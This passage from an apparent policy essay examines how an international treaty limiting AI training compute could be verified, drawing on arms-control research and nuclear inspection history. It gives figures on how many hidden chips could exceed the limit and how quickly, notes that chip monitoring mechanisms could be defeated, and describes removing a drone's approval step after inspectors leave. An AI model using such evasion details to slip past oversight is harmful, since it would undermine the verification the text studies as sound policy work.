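The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third of its previous level each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for four years, developers could match one of today's 10^24 FLOP models with 1/81 of the computation. The 16 unmonitored chips that would now need two years to train such a model could then train its equivalent in about nine days.

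To offer the same protection, the limit and the largest group of chips that could go unmonitored would both have to fall each year to a third of the previous year's level. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The limit therefore works only if the restrictions on research also work, and research is harder to monitor than chips.

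Downloadable models create another gap. A developer can improve a powerful model that someone else has published, using much less computation than the original training took. These models can't be recalled, so the draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in 73 days. Users can also get better results from a model without training it, by writing better instructions or letting it work on a problem for longer.

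In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't clear that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer just by doing research. That assumption is much weaker now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. If a permitted model can invent better training methods, inspectors need to know what its users are asking it to do, which is far harder to check than whether a data centre is training a new model.

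### The trade-off between transparency and security

A country that admits inspectors may reveal more than whether it is obeying the treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, one state might arm and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. But they must not reveal so much about the first state's forces that the second would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

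Suppose a state would cheat unless it faced at least a 60% chance of detection. If it could safely tolerate only inspections with a 40% chance of catching it, no agreement would work. But if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the model implies that the two states could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections more thorough.

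Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s fits this explanation. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The naval powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count reliably without inspections.

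The model assumes that a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. This is true of a limit on computation, at least in declared facilities, but not yet of a ban on unpredictable AI, because inspectors could have a complete copy of an AI system and still be unable to predict what it would do.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two factors affect how severe this trade-off is. The first is whether outsiders can tell a technology's military form from its civilian form, because inspectors have to look more closely if they can't. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because an inspector who examines something common may learn about many other things. Checks are most difficult when the two forms are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used.

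In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were on large open launch pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to regulate during the same decade. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

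Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Five were widely used and had military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Agreements failed for all of these except biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspections. With so few cases, the pattern is only suggestive. The following comparison applies the same two criteria to AI.

| Technology | Can outsiders recognise a violation? | What might inspectors learn besides? |
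|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Rarely, since vaccine work uses the same germs and equipment | Drug companies' trade secrets and gaps in defences |
| Long-range missiles | Usually, since about 1970 | Little beyond the missile force |
| Autonomous weapons | Rarely, since the difference may be only software | How the army's other drones work and how to defeat them |
| Large-scale AI training | They can see the data centre but not what it is computing | Models, customers' data and military work |

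Nuclear inspections offer some hope that limits on AI training could be verified. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but governments accept inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. Inspecting a large data centre would reveal much more. Inspectors might reduce this problem by measuring only how much training takes place, without seeing the model or the data. The draft agreement is much more intrusive for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, requiring developers to show their code and data. Banning these runs outright would cost companies more but expose fewer of their secrets.

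Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian AI, so they suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. They accept that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A government might accept that for a drone strike, but responding after the damage defeats the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

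Whether states agree to inspections depends on politics as well as technology. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states that expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks. A government that wanted an AI treaty would benefit from having workable inspection methods ready when such a change occurred.

### What inspectors could check

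The record of nuclear inspections is fairly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, though an undiscovered violation would not appear in this record. Earlier systems did fail. Inspectors enforcing the ban on new nuclear powers used to concentrate on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, governments greatly strengthened the system.

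Baker concludes that checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system they could expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. That growth took decades, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may advance significantly while diplomats are still negotiating.

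Scher and colleagues write that in 2025 governments could find data centres with more than 100,000 H100s from their size and power use, and probably ones with 10,000. They were unsure about 1,000, and thought finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Inspectors living on site could monitor known data centres with existing methods, or confirm that the chips were off.

Remote monitoring would take longer because chips would need built-in mechanisms that even a government couldn't secretly disable. Scher and colleagues expected these mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips could take another one or two years, so a programme that began in late 2025 might finish between 2028 and 2032. Less secure versions could be ready within months, but a rival's intelligence agency might defeat them.

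At the same efficiency as before, 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit in 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months, so inspectors might miss many violations of this main limit. Training a model with a hundred times as much computation would take 1,000 chips more than three years, and 10,000 chips about four months. Because the draft sets its limit low, a violation small enough to hide should still be well short of the danger the draft is meant to prevent, although better algorithms would gradually remove that margin.

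Other violations would probably stay hidden for longer. A few researchers with ordinary computers could look for a new approach to AI that needed little computation, and nobody could detect a stolen model on a hard drive from a building's power use. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive military sites. Governments might not sign without that exception, but they would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

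### Supervised drones and large data centres

Autonomous weapons are much harder to check than the training of the most powerful AI models. A drone that waits for a soldier to approve each target may have the same body, camera and warhead as one that doesn't. An army could show inspectors the supervised version and remove the approval step with a software update after they left. Inspectors who read all the software would learn only how the drone worked that day, and they would also learn how to fool it.

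Coe and Vaynman similarly compare two stages of building a nuclear bomb. Countries produce the uranium or plutonium slowly, in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, but can turn it into a weapon quickly, in small workshops on any of many military bases. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of stopping a bomb by watching the plants. Frontier training is like producing the material, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Switching a drone to autonomous mode is more like making the weapon, except that it may take only minutes.

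For autonomous weapons, governments might do better to check physical limits, such as range and warhead size, or to investigate strikes afterwards. These checks wouldn't prove that a person had approved each target, but they would limit or reveal some of the harm.

Inspectors would have to find a forbidden frontier training project while it was still using the chips, because a finished model is software that its owner can copy to places they don't know about. They would also need to miss far fewer violations than inspectors enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons. A few hundred undeclared autonomous drones might help an army win a battle, but if Scher and colleagues are right, a single undeclared superintelligence could kill everyone.
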